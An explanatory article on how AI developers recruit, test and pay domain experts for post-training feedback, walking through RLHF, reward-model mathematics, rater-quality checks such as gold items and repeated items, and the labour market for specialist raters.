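# Expert feedback in post-training: how domain specialists are chosen and how their judgement shapes AI models

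## Post-training and the points at which human judgement enters it

Expert feedback is the judgement that doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists contribute to the training of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Specialists write example answers, choose the better of two answers, or list what a good answer must contain, and developers convert that work into a training signal that changes how the model responds. This happens in post-training, which is all the training after a model's first and broadest phase. In 2022 developers mostly hired generalist contractors for the work. By 2025 and 2026 they were also hiring people who practise the relevant profession.

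In the first phase, pre-training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web, books, code and documents. In the RLHF Book lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. Nobody has to grade the model's predictions at this stage, because the text already contains the next token.

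After pre-training, a model has learned a good deal of pharmacology and law, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced more questions and mock-mystical replies about socks. A patient who typed in a question about two drugs might get an answer, a list of similar questions, or the next post in an imaginary forum thread.

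Post-training teaches a model to answer. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides it into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. In reinforcement learning, as Zhou explains in a series of articles for the publisher O'Reilly, it tries things and receives feedback on which attempts were better. Post-training was once a small finishing step. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that its share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while the share for pre-training fell from 67% to 7%.

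### One patient's question, step by step

Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Warfarin thins the blood, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. Ouyang and colleagues used the steps below to build InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later work.

People first have to choose which questions to include in the training set. For InstructGPT, the prompts came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors, whom the company called labellers. The labellers wrote most of the prompts for the first step, 11,295 out of about 12,700. If no labeller or customer asks about drug interactions, the model gets no training on such questions.

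The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a good answer to the patient, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer, or one like it, to similar questions. The example leaves out anything the writer does not know about warfarin. The InstructGPT demonstrations were mostly short. For prompts that labellers had written themselves, the median answer was 18 tokens, about one short sentence.

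In the third step, the model produces several answers and a person compares them. Suppose there are two, and both advise against ibuprofen and recommend paracetamol instead. Answer A is warm and fluent, and says that paracetamol has no effect on warfarin. Answer B is clumsier, but it warns that several days of regular paracetamol use can strengthen warfarin's effect, so the patient should tell the clinic that monitors the dose. A pharmacist picks B, but a careful reader with no medical training could easily pick A, since both answers address the obvious danger and A reads better.

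InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, because one ranking yields many pairwise comparisons (five answers give ten). To save money, most comparisons were given to only one labeller each, so there was no second opinion on them.

### How comparisons become a score

People cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, r. The standard formula links these numbers to the raters' choices:

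P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the formula for turning scores into preferences to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model converts the gap between the scores of responses A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%; by 2, 88%; by 3, 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, which is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift the whole scale so that their labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

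Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B, which the formula converts to an 88% chance that the rater chooses A. If the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.13 and the scores change little. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 2.13, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

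The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The reward model learns what the raters prefer, so if most of them like the fluent answer about paracetamol, similarly fluent answers earn high scores. Agreement among raters does not show that they are right. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but two people who have never heard of a drug interaction can agree because neither knows about it. Scoring an answer with a single number also simplifies what raters think. According to the RLHF Book lecture, real preferences change over time, depend on framing and have several dimensions. A doctor who finds one answer safer and the other clearer has to combine both judgements into one choice.

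Reinforcement learning comes next. The model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none with a human label), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far from its fine-tuned starting point. No person takes part in this loop, but the raters' earlier choices shape all of it, so one misjudged comparison about warfarin can affect answers about other drugs. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on preferred and rejected answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026), so human judgement still enters through the comparisons.

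Human judgement also enters, less visibly, through the instructions that raters receive. InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could predict the result accurately because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this tendency to hedge came partly from their instructions to labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, and the order of these priorities matters a good deal for a question about drugs.

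The final evaluation is also a human judgement. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and a separate group that had produced no training data ranked the models similarly. These results are good evidence that such people liked the answers better, but much weaker evidence that the medical answers were right.

### Tasks that a program can check

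For some tasks, developers can replace the rater and the reward model with a program that checks the model's answers. The program can run a sorting function on test cases, for example, or compare the solution of an equation with the known answer. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference training, which uses a learned judge, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program. Checking each answer this way costs almost nothing. People still have to write the problem and the test, but only once, and the model can then make thousands of attempts.

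A legal memo has no automatic test of its quality. Software can confirm that the cases it cites exist, but can hardly determine whether one of them helps the client less than the memo claims, or whether the memo has missed the limitation period. A diagnosis can name the right disease but leave out an urgent scan. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with open-ended medical questions, where a response may be partly correct, incomplete, or wrong in a way that harms a patient. Grading responses only as correct or incorrect misses these differences. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) places the vast majority of real-world tasks among those without an automatic test.

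The distinction between tasks a program can check and tasks that need human judgement is not always clear. A model can reach the right number in a mathematics problem through faulty steps, and a program that checks only the number will reward it. A medical question with five options and an answer key is as easy to check as arithmetic. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "semi-verifiable" for medical, legal and financial tasks that come with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader can check one by one. Lambert reports that training now relies heavily on AI graders where no program can verify the result. Someone still has to write the criteria, and physicians or lawyers are the obvious people to do it.

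This explains much of the demand for specialists. Once programs could score code and mathematics, human judges were left mostly with fields where an outsider struggles to tell a good answer from a bad one. Better models probably increased the demand further. A rater without a medical degree can reject an answer that rambles or ignores the question, but as models stop making those mistakes, more of the remaining errors resemble the one about paracetamol.

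### From forty contractors to specialist raters

OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, researchers had them flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then measured how often their labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75%. The researchers also scored candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of seven, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine, law or any other specialist field.

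*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and instruct raters, reports that 90% of these raters had an undergraduate or master's education, though only 19 people answered the questionnaire. Other developers of the period also wanted labellers with a good general education and excellent English, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

This was a reasonable choice given what customers then asked of the models. Nearly half of the prompts in the comparison data asked for a piece of writing, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. The researchers saw the limit of this choice. They generally told labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, and their instructions named medical and legal advice among the high-stakes subjects in which labellers should not trade a little truthfulness for a lot of helpfulness. Skipping keeps bad labels out of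 the data, but it also leaves the model with little human guidance in those fields.

Less public information is available about later models. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information from OpenAI about the raters for GPT-4 or its successors, so the move towards specialists is easier to follow in training methods and the labour market than in developers' own papers. Lambert's account of the methods begins with the three steps of InstructGPT. In 2024 developers added rewards based on checks by a program, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to its R1 model. In 2026 several developers began to train a separate model for each domain and then merge them into one.

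The labour market changed over the same years. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that trainers include laid-off corporate staff and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In China, 母 (2026), in *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (roughly, "In the age of AI, data labellers need more than a mouse"), reports that when the government listed "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020, recruits only had to be able to use a mouse and sit still. The chairman of one labelling company now estimates that machines can do 80% of general labelling and that the rest requires people who know the relevant industry.

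### Domain experts and crowd workers

A domain expert here is a person whose training or work experience lets them judge outputs in a field more accurately than an educated outsider can. A crowd worker is a paid rater recruited without regard to specialist knowledge, usually through an online platform. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used crowd workers from the platform CloudResearch Connect. It screened them by asking how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, and what one can cook with eggs and tomatoes. These questions are meant only to catch people who are not paying attention. InstructGPT's labellers fall between crowd workers and experts, because OpenAI chose them carefully but for qualities other than knowledge of a subject.

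Expertise in this sense depends on both the person and the task. A cardiologist is not an expert on shipping contracts, and may judge the warfarin answers less well than a pharmacist who handles such questions every day. The Chinese report gives more ordinary examples: labelling medical images requires knowledge of anatomy, labelling precise maps requires surveying, and labelling dialect speech requires linguistics. Some of InstructGPT's labellers used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. For that task, any fluent speaker would have been the expert, with or without a degree.

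The definition is based on accuracy, so a medical licence is evidence of expertise but does not guarantee it. This makes experts hard to identify, because accuracy is easiest to measure on questions that have a trusted answer, and developers most want experts for questions that don't have one.

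## How organisations find, test and monitor experts

An organisation that wants a pharmacist to judge answers about warfarin can ask one on its staff, call on a network of professionals it maintains, or pay a marketplace to recruit one. Employees know the organisation's standards and are easy to supervise, but they have other work, and few AI developers employ pharmacists. A developer that consults the same network repeatedly, as OpenAI does with clinicians on health questions, can learn whose judgement to trust. Developers also recruit for particular subjects. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard School music students on composition and with former investment bankers on entry-level Wall Street tasks.

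Marketplaces supply specialists in much larger numbers. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing present themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of their workers for *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine). Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking them for professionals. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and partners of consulting firms. Well-educated people who can't find enough work are easy to recruit. Handshake, a job-search platform for people early in their careers, joined the market in 2025, when job postings on its platform fell by more than 16% and applications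 per listing rose by 26%.

In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion and wrote that the company's network had more than five million experts. Both the valuation and the network size are the company's own figures. Eight months earlier, Dzieza reported that, according to Mercor, about 30,000 professionals worked on the platform in a given week, which is less than 1% of five million. The five million probably includes everyone the company could call on.

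In this market, "expert" can also include generalists. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) quotes an email inviting him to join the "Generalist Expert" network run by Mercor, the largest seller of specialists. The network's members write prompts and reference answers and grade general reasoning. Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

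### xAI's change from generalists to specialists

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had its own team of raters and called them AI tutors. In September 2025 it made staff take skills tests, which were meant to settle their future roles. Shortly afterwards it laid off about 500 people, including a third of its annotation team, and eliminated most generalist positions, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs as it shifts from generalist to specialist AI*. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* dates the email to the evening of Friday 12 September. The company promised to pay the tutors until their contracts ended, or until 30 November at the latest, but cut off their access to its systems at once. Both accounts rely on Business Insider.

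xAI announced on X that it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance. Neither account gives the team's size at the time, so it is hard to tell how many people xAI meant to hire.

By June 2026 xAI had reportedly stopped hiring specialists for Grok, though the evidence for this is weaker. Miller (2026) names no source in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, a short article on an investment site, and says that xAI has disclosed neither a reason nor a timeline. Miller suggests that scrutiny from state attorneys general made hiring less sensible, but this is a guess, and xAI may equally have had enough specialists or wanted to save money. None of these reports measures whether specialists improved Grok.

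### From job description to paid trial

A marketplace that needs people to judge answers about drug interactions must first decide who counts as an expert. A narrow definition such as "hospital pharmacists who manage patients on warfarin" yields few candidates, while a broad one such as "healthcare professionals" lets in dermatologists and dental hygienists. The definition may also change during the project. Dzieza describes a pattern in which a developer finds its model weak in chemistry, orders data from chemists, checks the effect on the model, and then may want only organic chemists, so the others leave the project. For some tasks, no qualification exists. One advertisement sought people who were experts in the humour of North American teenagers and could explain it in clear, logical language.

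The marketplace then checks credentials. A licensing register can confirm that a pharmacist of a certain name is in good standing, but not that the applicant is that pharmacist or will do the work herself. Remote hiring makes deception easier. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes a remote vacancy that drew AI-written applications and an impersonator. That was an ordinary job at a news organisation, and how often people with false credentials get into rating work is unknown. Mercor runs background checks, and a former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya had to accept one and install monitoring software before she could start.

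Before that, Katya was interviewed by an AI named Melvin, which had a male voice and asked questions based on details of her résumé. Mercor's first version of this tool, from mid-2023, ran structured 20-minute video assessments, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site. Such an interview can expose somebody who can't explain the jobs they claim to have held. But it tests how well candidates talk, while the work consists of reading two polished answers and noticing that one leaves out an interaction. A candidate may also have a chatbot open in another window. Automated interviews cost so little that the companies have no reason to limit them, and Katya applied for dozens of projects to get three.

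A work sample is closer to the job. A candidate who sees the two warfarin answers, picks B and explains why has shown the knowledge the task requires. However, someone who already knows the right answer has to mark the sample, and a few samples cover only a small part of a field. OpenAI used work samples to screen labellers for InstructGPT.

In a paid trial, the candidate does ordinary tasks for a few days. The organisation can see whether they follow long instructions and whether their fiftieth judgement is as careful as their first. It learns little about how they will cope when the instructions change. Whether companies pay for all of this preparation is disputed. Clarkson Law Firm, which has brought class actions against Scale AI and Surge AI, alleges that the companies did not pay workers for training time.

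### How much a credential predicts

A pharmacy degree surely raises the odds that a rater will spot a drug interaction. Among raters who all have the degree, it is less certain that those with longer or more distinguished careers are better at rating. *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* cites a long line of research on expert judgement that gives reasons to doubt it. One example, a 2016 review by White and colleagues, found no group of clinicians that was consistently more accurate than the others at predicting survival in palliative care. Another, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), found that information about a case's context could lead fingerprint examiners to wrong identifications. Knowing which of two answers came from the newer model could bias a rater in a similar way.

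In a 2002 paper, Shanteau and colleagues proposed judging experts by their performance. An expert should judge different cases differently and give similar answers when a case is repeated. An organisation can check both without knowing the right answer, which makes the method attractive for assessing work such as legal memos and treatment plans. However, someone can pass both checks and still be wrong.

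### Measuring accuracy with gold items

The most direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to mix in tasks whose answers the organisation already trusts, known as gold items. The rater shouldn't be able to tell which they are. If a rater is right with probability p, the 95% margin of error on n gold items is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a rater is right 80% of the time, a 20-item test has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so her score could easily fall between 62% and 98%. With 100 items the margin is about 8 points. Reducing it to 4 points takes about 400 items, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

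Suppose an organisation keeps everyone who scores at least 75%. The chance of passing then depends on the rater's true accuracy and on the length of the test:

| True accuracy | Passes with 20 items | Passes with 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing between two answers) | 2% | almost never |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | almost always |

A test of 20 questions is enough to screen out someone who is guessing, but it doesn't reliably separate a pharmacist who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time. The weaker pharmacist would pass about 40% of the time, and the stronger one would fail about 20% of the time.

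Longer tests are practical when a task takes a minute. But each task in Katya's first project involved writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a detailed checklist, and took several hours. A test of 100 gold items at three hours each would take 300 hours of a specialist's time. An overall score can also hide differences within a field. If the 100 items cover five areas of pharmacy equally, each area has only 20, and the margin for each is again about 18 points.

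Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for good gold items. The answer must be close to certain, because if careful raters split evenly on an item, their choices look like random guesses. The item must also resemble the ordinary work, or raters will recognise it and behave differently. They suggest a few tens of items, up to about a hundred, since a smaller set is easier to game.

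To shortlist comparisons, researchers ran an existing reward model over a set of them and kept those where its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. Human experts can then review the shortlist. In most of the six public datasets used to test the method, the model's prediction matched the human label on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

They also tried the disguised gold items on 90 raters from Prolific, a platform for recruiting crowd workers and study participants, alongside plain attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type of check, they compared raters who got every one right with those who missed at least one, looking at their accuracy on the rest of the work. The gap was wider with the gold items, so these were better at identifying weak raters.

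For specialist work I would expect this way of choosing items to be less useful, but the reason lies in the reward model.

A model trained mostly on lay preferences is most confident about comparisons that lay raters find easy. Gold items chosen because the model is confident about them catch careless raters but do little to test knowledge of the subject. The paracetamol comparison would test a pharmacist much better, but another pharmacist has to write it.

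### Audits, repeated items and bonuses

Many preference comparisons have no trusted answer, so companies commonly ask a senior person to check a sample of each rater's work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how large that sample must be. In their model, a rater judges some fraction of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. To tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one with reasonable confidence, the senior person must check 100 to 500 items per rater on three of the four public datasets they examined. The fourth requires far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear-cut.

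The number is so high because careful people disagree about close comparisons. If a careful rater prefers answer A with probability p, and the auditor prefers it with probability q, the two agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

In a close comparison where p and q are both 60%, a rater who is always careful agrees with the auditor 52% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 51.6% of the time. An audit of ordinary size can't detect that difference. When p and q are both 95%, the figures are 90.5% and 82.4%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

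For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly audit would mean checking a few hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the auditors to do the rating instead, but would then have to work out how to assess the auditors.

Their alternative is to give raters some items twice. A rater who guesses at random will match their earlier choice half the time, while a careful rater will nearly always match it. The probability of a match is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of the time the rater is careful and δ is the chance that a careful rater ends up guessing on the repeat. If δ is 10%, a rater who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches 86% of the time. This method needs no auditor and isn't affected by differences of taste between raters. But the assumption that δ stays small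 is least plausible for close comparisons, where a careful rater may well change their mind.

Repeated items also don't show whether a rater knows the subject. A rater who wrongly believes that paracetamol has no effect on warfarin will choose the same answer both times and get a perfect score for consistency, and so will someone who always picks the longer answer. An organisation that relies on repeats still needs a separate test of knowledge.

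Raters' quality is harder to measure when their pay depends on the result. Suppose a company pays a bonus to every rater who passes a test on gold items. If raters never changed their behaviour, adding items would make wrong verdicts exponentially rarer. But a rater who notices that the test has become reliable can reduce her effort until her work is only just good enough to pass, and the result then depends on luck again. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, with such raters, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items, so going from 20 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of less than three.

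Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this kind of pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. They measure how far the company falls short of the ideal case, in which it could observe quality directly. With steadily rising pay, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of monitored items, so going from 100 items to 200 halves it. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the same increase cuts it by only about a third. Frick and colleagues had earlier favoured pass-or-fail bonuses, but they assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, whereas raters can ease off a little at a time. These mathematical results are about raters' attention, and neither scheme can give raters knowledge they don't have.

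### AI-written work and deliberate sabotage

A rater who pastes every task into a chatbot can pass many of these checks, even though the client has paid for human judgement. The work arrives on time and matches any gold item that a model can easily answer correctly. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. One said that companies let people go "all the time" for using AI, and another shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

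An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. The document also tells them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to tell the person what made them suspicious. The signs they look for include repetitive words, too many dashes and work finished very quickly. These signs are weak evidence in any single case, since experienced specialists also work fast. Raters can hardly respond to a suspicion when they don't know what it is based on.

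Deadlines contribute to the problem. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her target time for writing a task that a model would fail fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting this, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

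Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Picking the worst answer does more damage to a reward model, because each reversed choice cancels an honest one, while random choices pull the scores in no particular direction. Gold items with two options should expose both habits, since someone who guesses scores about 50% and someone who always picks the worst answer scores close to zero. A contractor who picks wrong answers only on subtle items is much harder to catch, because few of those items have trusted answers.

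### Monitoring data and confidential work

To enforce their rules, marketplaces collect a good deal of information about their workers. One Mercor contractor told Dzieza that a program called Insightful tracked his time to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

That information can leak. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that a breach at a third party exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. At least seven class actions followed, alleging that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws in how it collected, monitored and shared data. Bindley (2026) covered the lawsuits for the Wall Street Journal. Screenshots of a doctor's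 or lawyer's computer could also expose a patient's record or a client's draft.

The material raters handle can also be sensitive. Cox had earlier reported on Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing personal information, and rated the responses. That report drew on internal documents and a worker's account, so confidentiality agreements had not kept the project secret.

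Those agreements are still strict. Projects have code names, managers refer only to "the client", and one Mercor contract lets workers say little more about their job than that they provide expertise in some field to a top AI lab. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence stops raters from using their experience to demand better pay. The secrecy also means that a pharmacist who has been right on hundreds of gold items at one company can't easily prove it to the next, which has to start again from her résumé.

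### Cancelled projects and working conditions

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people had been tagging Instagram videos, citing "scope changes". It then invited them to do the same work on a new project for 24% less pay. Workers on Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, use "the dash of death" to describe logging in and finding no tasks, which may be the only sign that they have lost the job.

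This is partly because developers buy data in batches. They pause after ordering each one to test its effect on the model, then change the order or go to another supplier. A senior employee of a major data company told Dzieza that suppliers keep their workers uninformed because developers keep the suppliers uninformed. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is project work, which can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

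Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as projects went on. But Mercor's early recruits described good treatment, and a playwright was earning $10,000 a month. The interviews can't establish how common either experience is. Futurism cites a study, mentioned in a documentary by the journalist Karen Hao, in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year. The study covered data workers in general, so the figure may not apply to specialists.

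These conditions also affect the data. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris was so afraid of missing his time targets that he turned off the tracking software and worked unpaid. The company's records then understate how long careful work takes, and any target based on them will be too short. When a project ends abruptly, the company may also lose raters whose accuracy it has spent weeks measuring. After the Meta project closed, people who moved to its replacement didn't know whether they had to repeat their assessments.

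Courts may decide how much of this can continue. Three class actions filed against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's report accuse it of wrongly classifying workers as independent contractors, who receive no overtime pay or paid leave. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale AI is settling. According to Clarkson Law Firm, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A practising pharmacist might meet the last condition, but the first two look harder to prove for a company that sells training data and tracks its workers' time to the second.

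## Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections from experts

A pharmacist who has passed these tests can write a full answer, choose between the model's answers, mark the steps of its reasoning, or edit its draft. These tasks draw on the same knowledge, but they give the training algorithm different data and take different amounts of her time.

### Full example answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes each token in a full example answer, or demonstration, more likely. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 95% has a penalty of 0.05, while one with a probability of 1% has a penalty of 4.6. The model would have chosen most of the words in a pharmacist's answer about warfarin anyway, so it learns mainly from the words to which it gave a low probability. These may include the warning about paracetamol, but also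 the pharmacist's habits of phrasing, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the words that matter from those that don't.

A demonstration can contain something the model would never have written, unlike a choice between two of the model's own answers. But it is slow to produce, and it shows one good answer without showing which others would be acceptable or dangerous. Experts' published writing can sometimes be used instead. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers who compared two excerpts without being told the sources preferred the AI's writing to that of expert writers.

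Training a model to imitate examples doesn't always improve it, even when the examples are better than its usual work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked in a model's answers, then had the model rewrite the disliked ones. Fine-tuning on the improved answers barely changed the model's Elo rating, which was 1383 before and 1377 after. The model had written the improvements itself, so they may have taught it little new.

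### Choices between answers

When the pharmacist chooses B over A, the algorithm gets at most one bit of information. She spends most of her time reading the answers. CH-Wang's annotators took 419 seconds to choose between each pair of long answers, or about nine choices an hour. When they also marked passages and gave reasons, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. The model then rewrote each disliked passage separately, so one pair of answers yielded about ten training pairs instead of one.

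The model trained on these small rewrites reached 1634 Elo points, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices. At that gap, human judges would prefer the first model's answers about 73% of the time. However, the human test used only 40 prompts, and the true gap could be from 4 to 247 points. When the researchers used only as many rewrite pairs as ordinary pairs, the model still reached 1620, so the content of the pairs apparently mattered more than their number.

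For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

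The researchers then discarded any pair for which a rater had found neither answer valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement on the pairs that were left was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filtering raised that figure, so it doesn't reliably show how often two engineers would agree before filtering.

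Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the English comparisons raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. Unexpectedly, a reward model trained only on the engineers' comparisons picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in one benchmark, barely better than guessing, while one trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons managed 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were the cause, because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness.

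Experts can also supervise comparisons rather than make them. In *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators spent two months ranking answers to about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety. Eight research experts supported the annotators, checked their work and sent poor items back. The rankings yielded over 120,000 pairs of answers. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. If every answer was poor, the annotator wrote a correct one. If all the answers were equally good, the annotator added deliberate errors to one of them to create a usable pair.

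The annotators also wrote down their reasons. A reward model trained only on their choices ranked all the answers correctly for about half of the test questions. Training it to write out the annotators' reasons before scoring improved this by 5%, or by 17% when GPT-4o first expanded the terse originals. When the researchers gave the model the human reasons during the test, the figure rose to about 90%. The test had only 170 pairs, but the result suggests that recording only the choice loses much of what an annotator knows.

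### Random errors and shared errors

Raters make mistakes, and the damage depends on whether the mistakes lean in one direction. Take the two warfarin answers again, and suppose that competent raters would choose B, the one with the paracetamol warning, 90% of the time. Now suppose that raters record the wrong choice 30% of the time, at random. B then wins

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

or 66% of comparisons. The reward model learns the gap between the two scores as the log-odds of B winning. Without errors the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With them it is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. B still scores higher, but the signal is much weaker. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1 for straying from the starting model, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of B over A by nine, and a gap of 0.66 only about doubles them.

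Shared errors, by contrast, can reverse the preference the model learns. Suppose 40% of raters know about the interaction and choose B 90% of the time, while the other 60% don't know about it and choose the more fluent A 90% of the time. B now wins 42% of comparisons (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). The learned gap is −0.32, and training pushes the model towards A, the answer without the warning.

| Raters' errors | One rater chooses B | Learned score gap | Majority of nine chooses B |
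| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | +2.2 | 99.9% |
| Random, 30% of the time | 66% | +0.66 | 84% |
| Shared by 60% of raters | 42% | −0.32 | 31% |

Hiring more raters helps with random errors but makes shared ones worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could be one source of shared errors, because stress may shift many raters' judgement in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured the effect.

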